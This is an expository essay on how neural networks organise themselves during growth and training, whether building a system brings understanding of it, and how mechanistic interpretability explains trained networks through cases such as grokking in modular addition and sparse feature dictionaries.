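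The response to damage may be more uniform than the internal grouping. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) measured how injury changes the flow of information between cells, first in a lizard and then in a butterfly, a fish and a T. rex, and found broadly the same response in all four.

### Growing a network

The human genome has roughly 30,000 active genes but the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genes cannot list the connections one by one and have to encode rules for growing them. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) applies the same idea to artificial neural networks, using a small program that runs in every neuron of a growing network. Neurons exchange messages with their neighbours and update their internal states. One part of the program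 uses a neuron's state to determine whether it produces a new neuron, and another sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins. An evolutionary search improves the program by testing the networks it grows.

A program with 162 parameters grew a single neuron into a network of 10 neurons and 33 connections that balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly in 100 trials. Landing a simulated spacecraft was harder. An 868-parameter program grew a network of 16 neurons and 78 connections that averaged 116 points, short of the 200 needed to solve the task, and its results varied widely with the terrain.

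These programs do not yet compress information as genomes do, since a program with 162 parameters grows a network with only 33 weights. Growing the network for longer would eventually give it more weights than the program has parameters, because the program stays the same size, but larger networks did not always perform better. In a version trained by gradient descent, the score on the landing task rose to 130 with 37 neurons and fell back to 110 with 77. Najarro and colleagues therefore want programs that also learn when to stop growing. Their networks grow the same way whatever happens to them in use, and the team did not test whether they could repair themselves.

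Later programs removed the first of these limits. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) describes a successor that adds and removes connections while the network performs its task. Risi and other colleagues found that growth produces useful controllers only if the neurons stay different from each other. The designer can encourage this by letting neurons inhibit their neighbours.

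It is harder to show that a grown network has a better structure than an engineered one. In *Structure as Computation* (2026), developmental rules produced 5,000 cells, of which 85 matured into neurons, with 200,400 connections among them. The network recognised handwritten digits no better than chance at first, but got about 92% right after one pass through the training images. The paper presents this as unusually rapid learning. But a plain linear classifier with no grown structure can also reach about 92% on these digits, so the result is weak evidence that the 85 neurons help.

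### Large networks trained by gradient descent

The designer of a large network does not draw a target form. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what she does specify. There is an architecture, a set of data, an objective that measures the error, and a learning rule with its starting weights. For the rule, the basic version is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

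where θ is the list of all the weights, L the error, ∇L the gradient, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each weight, and η the learning rate. Everything in this formula is open to inspection. Yet Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory they call learning mechanics to emerge, say that engineers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error".

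Small design choices can greatly affect how well a network learns. Stein and Raidl cite two experiments on the random starting weights. In one, changing only the range of these weights altered the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In the other, a network learned its task with one spread of starting weights and failed to learn it at all with another.

Training a large model takes too much computation for engineers to try many hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the designer chooses and training does not change. Engineers would like to find good hyperparameters on a small model and copy them to the large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. But copying the learning rate tends to fail. If every weight into a neuron moves by a similar small amount in a helpful direction, the neuron's input changes in proportion to the number of weights.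 A learning rate that suits layers of 100 neurons can therefore cause changes 100 times too large in layers of 10,000.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to rescale each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that a training step has a similar effect at any width. With a common learning algorithm, for instance, the learning rate of the inner layers has to halve when their width doubles. The best settings then stay nearly the same as the network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published version of the same size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

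Scaling laws help with a different decision, namely how large to make the model and how much text to give it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. L is the average error in predicting the next token. The first term is the error that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word. The other two terms are the error added by having too few weights and too little text.

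The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a designer with a fixed computing budget can increase one only by reducing the other. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes a similar amount of computation, and the formula gives it an error of 1.94. Hoffmann's team trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Other researchers later reanalysed the data and got somewhat different constants, so the exact numbers are less certain than the form of the law.

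OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few engineers can extrapolate that far. The method is a very successful coarse-graining because it uses two or three numbers in place of the state of billions of weights.

But the formula predicts little besides the average error. Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60% on an exam covering 57 subjects, and nobody could have predicted these scores from the formula. Rare abilities barely affect the average. Suppose that answers to sums make up one token in a million and that a model's error on them falls from 5 to 0. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average error has fallen by only 0.000005, far less than the difference between two training runs.

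A model's overall score does not show which mechanisms have formed inside it. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen, 2020) describes 100 copies of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of their last layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, some copies got nothing right and the best got 66%. Some had evidently learned to rely on shared words much more than others.

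### Whether training is self-organisation

The weights in a large network become ordered without anyone planning the order, but they do so in response to an error signal that depends on the whole network. Stein and Raidl do not think this rules out self-organisation. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which in turn depends on all the weights, so the weights and the gradient affect each other. They compare this to predators and prey, where the size of the prey population limits how many hunts succeed and each successful hunt reduces the population. Population size is a property of the whole system, but it does not act as a controller.

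Li and colleagues count supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, as engineering optimisation and describe it as "designed top-down". Their examples of self-organisation are ant colonies and drone swarms. They put large language models in a third class, in which abilities appear with scale, but say that these do not organise themselves either. The boundaries are not very clear. For example, large vision models are in the same class as language models, but many of them use supervised learning.

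The rules used in gradient training are more local than they look, which weakens one objection to calling it self-organising. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient, changes the weight from neuron i to neuron j by −η aᵢδⱼ, where aᵢ is the output of neuron i and δⱼ is an error signal that neuron j gets from the neurons it feeds into. Each of these two numbers is available at one end of the connection. The procedure does need central timing, because the signals have to go forwards through the whole network and then back before the weights change. But Kohonen's self-organising map also has a central step, in which the computer compares all the units to find the winner, and hardly anyone objects to calling that map self-organising.

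Li and colleagues' objection is stronger if it is about who chose the goal. A person chose the error that training reduces and supplied the answers, whereas nobody gave predators the goal of reducing the prey population. By Haken's test, a system can be influenced from outside and still self-organise, provided the influence does not impose the structure. Training imposes some structure and leaves the rest open. If people label thousands of photographs as cats or dogs, the network's ability to tell them apart comes from outside. But the labels do not specify which neurons should detect ears, or whether any should. What each neuron detects results from the weights' influence on each other and from regularities in the photographs.

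So whether training is self-organisation depends on the property in question, just as the swarm's positions became more ordered while its velocities became less ordered. Training can self-organise the internal structure that produces the rewarded behaviour, but not the rewarded behaviour itself. Much of a language model's behaviour can also be self-organised, because the objective rewards only the prediction of the next word.

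Li and colleagues define the degree of control as the share of uncertainty about a system's next state, given its present state and disturbances from the environment, that the control input accounts for. Any remaining uncertainty leaves room for self-organisation. In ordinary training, the result depends on how the engineer classifies the randomly drawn training examples. If she counts them as control input, they fully determine the next weights, so the degree of control is 1. If she counts them as part of the environment, no uncertainty remains and the measure is undefined. If she still counts them as part of the environment but adds random noise to the updates, the degree of control is 0.

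Li and colleagues make a useful distinction between control while a system runs and control while somebody designs it. A neural cellular automaton is heavily controlled during design but not at all while it runs. Training compares the whole picture with the target thousands of times, but the finished lizard regrows its tail using only exchanges between neighbouring cells. A finished image classifier, by contrast, passes each picture through its layers once, and its weights stay fixed. If it organises itself at all, it does so during training, so an engineer who wants to influence its internal structure has to act before or during training.

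## Whether building a system brings understanding of it

Philosophers and scientists have defended several versions of the idea that the maker of a system understands it better than anyone else. It seems natural to apply this idea to an engineer who trains a network, even though she doesn't choose its weights.

### Vico, Feynman and Braitenberg

In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote that "the true is precisely what is made". *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010), a book that teaches cognitive science through LEGO robots, traces the idea of understanding by building back to him. Vico thought that only God could know nature, because God had made it. He wanted philosophers to study law and civil society, which people had made.

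The physicist Richard Feynman had "What I cannot create, I do not understand" written on his blackboard when he died in 1988. In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". He thought it was easier to invent a machine that does something than to work out from the outside how an existing machine does it.

Feynman's sentence implies that being able to create something is necessary for understanding it. People who build things to understand them like to quote it, but their approach depends on the converse, that creating something is sufficient for understanding it. Vico seems to have believed both, since he treated the true and the made as the same thing. Braitenberg only compared the difficulty of two tasks.

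If "create" means physically making something, understanding doesn't require it. Astronomers can explain why stars shine and predict eclipses centuries ahead, but they can't make a star or a moon. Feynman probably meant working out a result for oneself, because the same blackboard had the line "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved". In this sense his test is strict but reasonable. A programmer who could write an image-recognition network directly, without training it, would pass.

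Vico's own example, civil society, is a problem for the view that making something is sufficient for understanding it. People made civil society, but nobody planned most of it. Adam Ferguson observed in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design. Everyone who speaks a language helps to make it, yet linguists still have to study its grammar. A trained network is more like a language in this respect than like a drafted law.

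### A vehicle with two sensors

Braitenberg illustrated his law with imaginary vehicles. One has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and each sensor controls one motor, which runs faster the more light the sensor receives. Suppose a lamp ahead and to the left makes the left sensor read 6 and the right one 4, and each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals the reading of the sensor that controls it. If each sensor controls the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. Crossing the wires makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle veers towards the lamp. With wheels 10 cm apart, it turns by (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second.

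Braitenberg also considered vehicles in which light slows the motors down. If the speed is then 10 minus the reading, there are four cases.

| Wiring | Effect of light on motor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Direction | Speed near the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | Speeds it up | 6 | 4 | Away | Higher |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | 4 | 6 | Towards | Higher |
| Same side | Slows it down | 4 | 6 | Towards | Lower |
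| Crossed | Slows it down | 6 | 4 | Away | Lower |

*Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review by Shalizi, describes the behaviour of the vehicles in Braitenberg's book as fear, aggression, love, and affection combined with a wandering eye.

Inventing these vehicles takes a few minutes. Working out how one is wired by watching it is harder. Two of the vehicles turn towards a lamp with the same wheel speeds at first, so an observer cannot tell which one she is watching until it gets closer. When the sensors read 8 and 6, both vehicles still turn at the same rate, but the one with crossed wires moves forward at 7 cm per second and the other at 3. She may also never think of such simple wiring, and suppose instead that the vehicle recognises lamps and plans a route to them. Braitenberg warned that "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity".

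Someone who builds a vehicle knows its wiring, and so has all the information needed to predict its behaviour, but may still fail to predict it. Dawson and colleagues describe a student who built two light-seeking LEGO vehicles and mounted a lamp on the back of one so that the other would follow it in a convoy. The second vehicle never followed, even after she made brighter lamps. Other people noticed that the two robots were interacting in complicated ways, which she had missed because she was looking for a convoy.

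Dawson and colleagues conclude that builders should choose some interesting parts, set them going and be open to whatever happens. This may be good advice for students, but it shows a limit of Braitenberg's law. Invention is easiest when the inventor can accept any interesting result, and it can be very hard when the target is fixed, as the density classification task showed.

### Many structures for one behaviour

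Analysing a system is harder than inventing one, partly because many different structures can produce the same behaviour. An analyst has to find out which of them the system actually has, while any of them would do for an inventor.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) counted such structures for a small neural circuit that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order. The researchers simplified the circuit to three model neurons connected by seven synapses. They had five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. This gave

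5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

circuits, and they simulated all of them.

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original total, every feature was within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength, from zero to the strongest the researchers had tried.

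The exception was a synapse between two of the neurons, which had to be weak in nearly all the working circuits and is also weak in real lobsters. So Prinz and colleagues did learn something about the animal from their simulations, but they learned it by comparing hundreds of thousands of working circuits. Someone who had built only one would not have known which of its properties mattered. The wiring was also not enough to predict the rhythm, because circuits with identical synapses but different neurons often behaved very differently, for no obvious reason.

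Other models give similar results. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* studied artificially evolved circuits that all produced the same type of rhythm, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. It is less certain that real animals vary this much, and Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenge that conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, using their own experiments and models. But even if all lobsters had the same circuit, a biologist could not identify it from the rhythm alone. She would need more evidence, such as how the circuit responds to the chemicals that alter the rhythm in a living lobster. Prinz and colleagues expect that fewer of their circuits would also respond correctly to those chemicals.

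Building a simple mechanism that works can still refute an argument that a behaviour needs a more complicated one. Female crickets find males by following their song, and biologists commonly assumed that one mechanism recognises the song and another locates it. Dawson and colleagues describe a robot that Barbara Webb and her team built to test a simpler idea. Its four-neuron circuit turned it towards the side the sound came from. The robot followed the song, did worse when the researchers changed the song's rhythm, and could choose one of several songs playing at once. It had no separate mechanism for recognising songs, but the timing of its neurons made it sensitive to the right rhythm. Webb's team concluded that much of the evidence for a separate recogniser in crickets was insufficient, though they had not shown that crickets work like the robot.

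### A minimal cell

In 2016 the biologists Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium whose genome is smaller than that of any known natural cell that can reproduce independently. They had chosen its 473 genes and synthesised the whole genome chemically. But they did not know what 149 of the genes, almost a third, did for the cell.

The first design relied mainly on what biologists already knew, and it did not produce a living cell. The researchers then disrupted genes at random in a working bacterium to find out which it needed. This revealed many genes that a cell can survive without but needs in order to grow well, which explained the failure. Three rounds of design, synthesis and testing led to the final version. Trying to build the cell therefore taught the researchers a lot about which genes it needs, but much less about why.

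Others have since reduced the number of unexplained genes. In 2019 Marian Breuer and colleagues studied a slightly larger version of the cell, with 493 genes. The function of about 90 was still unclear, and 30 of these were essential for life. Two years later, James Pelletier and colleagues found that the original minimal cells, which grew into irregular shapes, looked normal again when seven of the genes the designers had removed were restored. Two of the seven were known cell division genes, but the researchers could control the cells' shape without knowing exactly what the other five did.

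These biologists took the genes from a natural bacterium, so a follower of Vico might object that they did not really make them. But if making something requires inventing every part of it for a reason, Vico's principle becomes much weaker, because it applies only to makers who already knew what each part was for. Venter's team had written a version of Feynman's sentence into the DNA of an earlier synthetic cell, but they misquoted it as "What I cannot build, I cannot understand" and had to correct it later.

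Building a system, even with full access to the result, is not enough to understand it in every sense. Lillicrap and Kording point out that anyone with the weights of a trained network has a complete description of it, yet nobody they know feels that they grasp how it works. Biologists' ignorance about cells is still partly due to the difficulty of measuring what happens inside them, but engineers don't have that difficulty with a trained network.

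### Knowing the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording think that, for the moment, we understand a neural network best through its architecture, its objective and its learning rule. These fit on a few pages, and a person who knows them can do new things with them. For example, someone who knows how an image classifier was made can train another one to recognise birds or tumours, while someone who has only the trained weights can use it for the task it already does.

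The weights are much harder to summarise. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019, efforts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had not readily got below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't interpret the compressed versions either. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. No one could derive these facts from a general principle, so a system that knows about balloons has to store them. They give neuroscientists the same advice, which is to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

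Knowing a network's training recipe gives an engineer only some kinds of understanding of it. She knows the network's history in outline and can control which network she gets next. With the help of scaling laws, she can also predict the average error. But the recipe doesn't enable her to trace the path that the weights took, correct one mistake in the network she has, predict its answer to a new prompt, or break the network down into parts by function.

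A network's recipe, meaning its architecture, objective and learning rule, cannot explain why networks made in the same way differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model with the same recipe, but some relied on shared words much more than others. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) compares explanations based on the recipe to evolutionary explanations in biology. They can show why a structure is useful, but the link from the recipe to the trained network "is typically not rigorous". Similarly, knowing that a long neck helps a giraffe reach leaves does not explain how its heart pumps blood up to its head.

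### Whether learning must stay opaque

A better theory might explain how the training process produces the network, though Stein and Raidl are pessimistic about this. They agree that anyone with the code, data and settings has a complete description of the training process, but they trace learning opacity to three properties of the process itself.

The results of training a neural network are sensitive to its starting weights. Stein and Raidl report a difference of up to 12 percentage points between two ways of choosing these weights. They note that the winning error rate in the main image recognition contest fell by only slightly more, 13.7 points, between 2012 and 2017. An engineer can rarely tell in advance, even roughly, how a given choice will affect training. In Stein and Raidl's terms, engineers lack pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to foresee the general consequences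 of a choice without calculating them and to get the behaviour one wants.

Feedback between the weights may be why nobody has found a useful formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, which is risky. Stein and Raidl cite work showing that such experiments often favour the result the researchers hoped for, and that others have been unable to reproduce some of them.

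The remaining property is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one experiment, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the network trained with the altered image gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. The alteration was designed to cause errors, so an accidental change of that size would probably do much less. But the experiment shows that someone who looks through the training data can miss a detail that matters.

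Learning depends on all three properties, so removing them would change how networks learn. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, and that reducing it "might be a pipe dream" unless systems are built to be interpretable from the start. But they also call coarse-graining a promising route, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

One of their own examples shows why sensitivity does not rule out understanding. It is the logistic map, a simple model of a population that changes from one generation to the next:

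xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

If the population starts at 0.51, it is at 0.530 after ten generations. If it starts at 0.52, it is at 0.996. But mathematicians have an exact formula for every generation,

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀),

and they can prove that from almost any starting point the population spends about 20% of its time above 0.9. A forecast for the hundredth generation would require an extremely precise starting value, but the 20% requires hardly any information about it.

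Neural networks are far more complicated than this example, and nobody has a comparable formula for them. The example shows only that a process can be sensitive in its details and still have simple, predictable summaries. Whether neural network training has enough such summaries is an empirical question.

### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that building a system does bring understanding of it. They expect a theory of neural network training that resembles physics, predicts averages and other coarse quantities, and leaves out most individual weights. They call this theory learning mechanics and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

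To begin with, theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. The smallest useful example has two weights in a row, so it multiplies its input by u = w₁w₂. Suppose the correct answer is to multiply by a. If both weights start out small and equal, and the inputs have a typical size of 1, training in very small steps changes u at the rate

du/dt = 2u(a − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches a. Starting from u = 0.001, the network gets halfway to its target after 1.0 units of time if a is 4, and after 3.5 units if a is 1. Under suitable starting conditions, a large network without nonlinear neurons behaves like many such networks side by side. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and each pattern appears fairly suddenly after a long wait. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so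 the model may explain some of the jumps that people have called emergent.

Theorists can also simplify a network by imagining it to be infinitely large, much as physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of particles and then apply it to the air in a room. Using this approach, they found two kinds of training, called lazy and rich. In lazy training, the weights barely move, but their tiny changes add up to the right output. In rich training, the neurons change what they respond to. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Theory can explain why this one number, chosen before training, changes the way the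 network learns.

Some macro-level quantities follow simple laws that researchers first found by experiment, of which scaling laws are the best known. Another law concerns the curvature of the error, which is how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from a low point. In a valley with curvature λ, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on all their data at every step, the curvature typically climbs to this limit and stays close to it, yet training continues to work. Theorists have since explained much of this. The overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. They still lack a good explanation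 of why the curvature climbs.

Researchers also understand some hyperparameters well enough to stop treating each as a separate problem. One result is the method for copying settings from small models to large ones. Another is that an engineer can often double both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, halve the number of steps, and get nearly the same course of training.

Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators that turn random noise into pictures can produce almost identical pictures from the same noise, even when their architectures differ. Larger and better networks also tend to have more similar internal representations. If this similarity is universal, researchers would not need a new theory for every network. But Simon and colleagues admit that the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

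Simon and colleagues also reply to sceptics. Some point out that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that today's networks are recent, experiments on them take few resources, and other sciences also took decades. To those who think large language models are too complicated, they reply that theories of small pieces are already useful. Others want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think people need both. They answer those who care only about what a model does by comparing learning mechanics to physics and the study of behaviour to psychology, with interpretability as the biology in between. Some sceptics expect AI to understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can follow either way. Their forecast about breakthroughs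 could be wrong, but the point about oversight would still hold.

This evidence supports a partial theory better than it supports the confident title of Simon and colleagues' paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The exactly solvable networks leave out important features of real ones. Nobody can reliably calculate a scaling law's exponents from the data and the architecture without training any models. The researchers also concede that theory plays little role in the daily work of training networks.

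### Where the two positions conflict

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "opacity". Simon and colleagues, who use the word to mean hidden information, write that the central challenge is complexity and not opacity. Stein and Raidl, who use it to mean a lack of understanding, say that complexity causes opacity. Both groups agree that nothing about training is hidden. They also largely agree about individual weights, since Simon and colleagues consider a detailed theory that tracks every weight in a practical network "all but hopeless".

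Stein and Raidl do disagree with Simon and colleagues about coarse features of training, such as how fast a network learns and what kind of solution it reaches. Stein and Raidl count these as part of learning opacity too, and they list training at the limit of 2/η as a puzzling phenomenon, while Simon and colleagues present it as largely explained. Stein and Raidl also say that there are very few principled guidelines for choosing the starting weights, so engineers often guess. Simon and colleagues can point to rules for adjusting these weights to the size of the network. Some guesswork remains, because an engineer still finds good settings for the small model by trial and error. But the rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that reducing the opacity of ordinary networks is an unrealistic hope.

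Learning mechanics has made less progress on explaining what a particular network has learned. A theory of averages could predict that all of McCoy's copies would do well on ordinary sentences without identifying which ones relied on shared words. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

How a network learns can sometimes be predicted even when it is sensitive to the starting weights. Howe could forecast the order in which 30 small networks would learn to continue repeated passages, although the networks differed only in those weights. But this required knowing which simpler component to watch for, which researchers had learned by looking inside trained networks.

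## How the behaviour of trained networks is explained

Interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the steps of the network's computation. Researchers often compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) do in *Unboxing the Black Box*.

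They also define the two things researchers look for, features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network encodes and people can interpret, such as a curve in an image. It corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity, so it can involve many neurons. A circuit is a minimal set of connected neurons or features that performs a task. However, Simon and colleagues point out that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

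Researchers can record a network's activity to learn what information is present at each point, but they have to change something and watch the effect to learn whether the network uses that information.

### A network that learned to add

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

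From the weights and activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network added. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

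cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score for a candidate answer c has five cosine terms, one for each of the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer, so that answer gets the highest score. With a single frequency, k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it only slightly less, 0.998. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

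To check this account, the researchers used ablation, which means removing part of a network or replacing its output to see whether a behaviour depends on that part. The table gives the network's prediction error after several such changes. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have an error of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
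| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that carry those frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The trigonometric formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores. The other 5% remained unexplained, as did 79 neurons that no simple formula fitted well, though the network could evidently produce the right answer without them.

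Nanda and colleagues also used ablation to explain the sudden jump in accuracy. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies to see how much the network relied on memorised sums, and removed everything else to see how well the trigonometric method already worked. The network memorised its sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric method, but its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, when the network got rid of what it had memorised.

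### What later work corrected

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon found a network that used a different method of addition from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. Their task was addition on a clock with 59 hours (modulo 59), and they kept the network's attention constant. Attention sets how much a transformer takes from each input. They called the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

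In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 3, and the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies further out in the same direction. Every pair that adds up to 6 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 12. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

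If a network uses the Pizza method, its score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, which the Clock formula does not predict. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Without an alternative to compare it with, the Clock formula might have seemed to fit reasonably well.

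Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in architecture can lead to different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagreed after comparing hundreds of trained networks. They also re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and found that the first layer of neurons in both received midpoints of the Pizza type. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, kept both positions on the circle. The Pizza arrangement is a flattened version of that arrangement.

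McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare what all these networks have in common to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together single out one. The number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock.

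The findings about the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final scores have held up since 2023, but the account of how the network combines the two numbers has changed. A neuron that receives the sum of the cosines and passes on only positive values already produces terms that depend on a + b, so attention does not have to multiply the cosines. The ablations had shown convincingly that the frequencies mattered, but they were a weaker test of how the network combines the numbers.

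Multiplication on a clock was harder to explain, because the network seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that it looked this way because researchers had analysed it with the mathematics of addition. On a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers is thus the same as adding their exponents. Once the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, the network turned out to use only a few frequencies, like the network for addition. Park concludes from modular addition that people could decode that network only because they could recognise the mathematics in it. The multiplication case supports this, because the network's regularity was hidden until researchers analysed it with the right mathematics.

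### Splitting activity into features

Most neurons in the modular addition network respond to one frequency. But Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the vast majority of the language model neurons his colleagues looked at responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. This is probably because a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, for example

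d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the neurons' activity is (−1, 1.74), the second feature is present with strength 2. Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the feature, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. The arrangement works only if few features are present at once. When all three are equally strong, they cancel out and the activity is zero.

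A sparse dictionary is a list of such directions, and it answers the question of which concepts are active at some point in the network. To make one, researchers record the activity x of a layer for a very large number of words. They then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to write each x as a sum of directions, x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, while keeping most of the strengths fᵢ at zero. It does so by reducing

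‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives simpler descriptions that miss more of the activity. Finally, people or another AI system read the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating, and thinks that even a small model may have a billion. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so at least that feature affects what the model says. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the technical report by Adly Templeton and colleagues, states that about 65% of the 34 million entries in its largest dictionary of features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The dictionaries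 captured at least 65% of the variation in the activity of the layer they described, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

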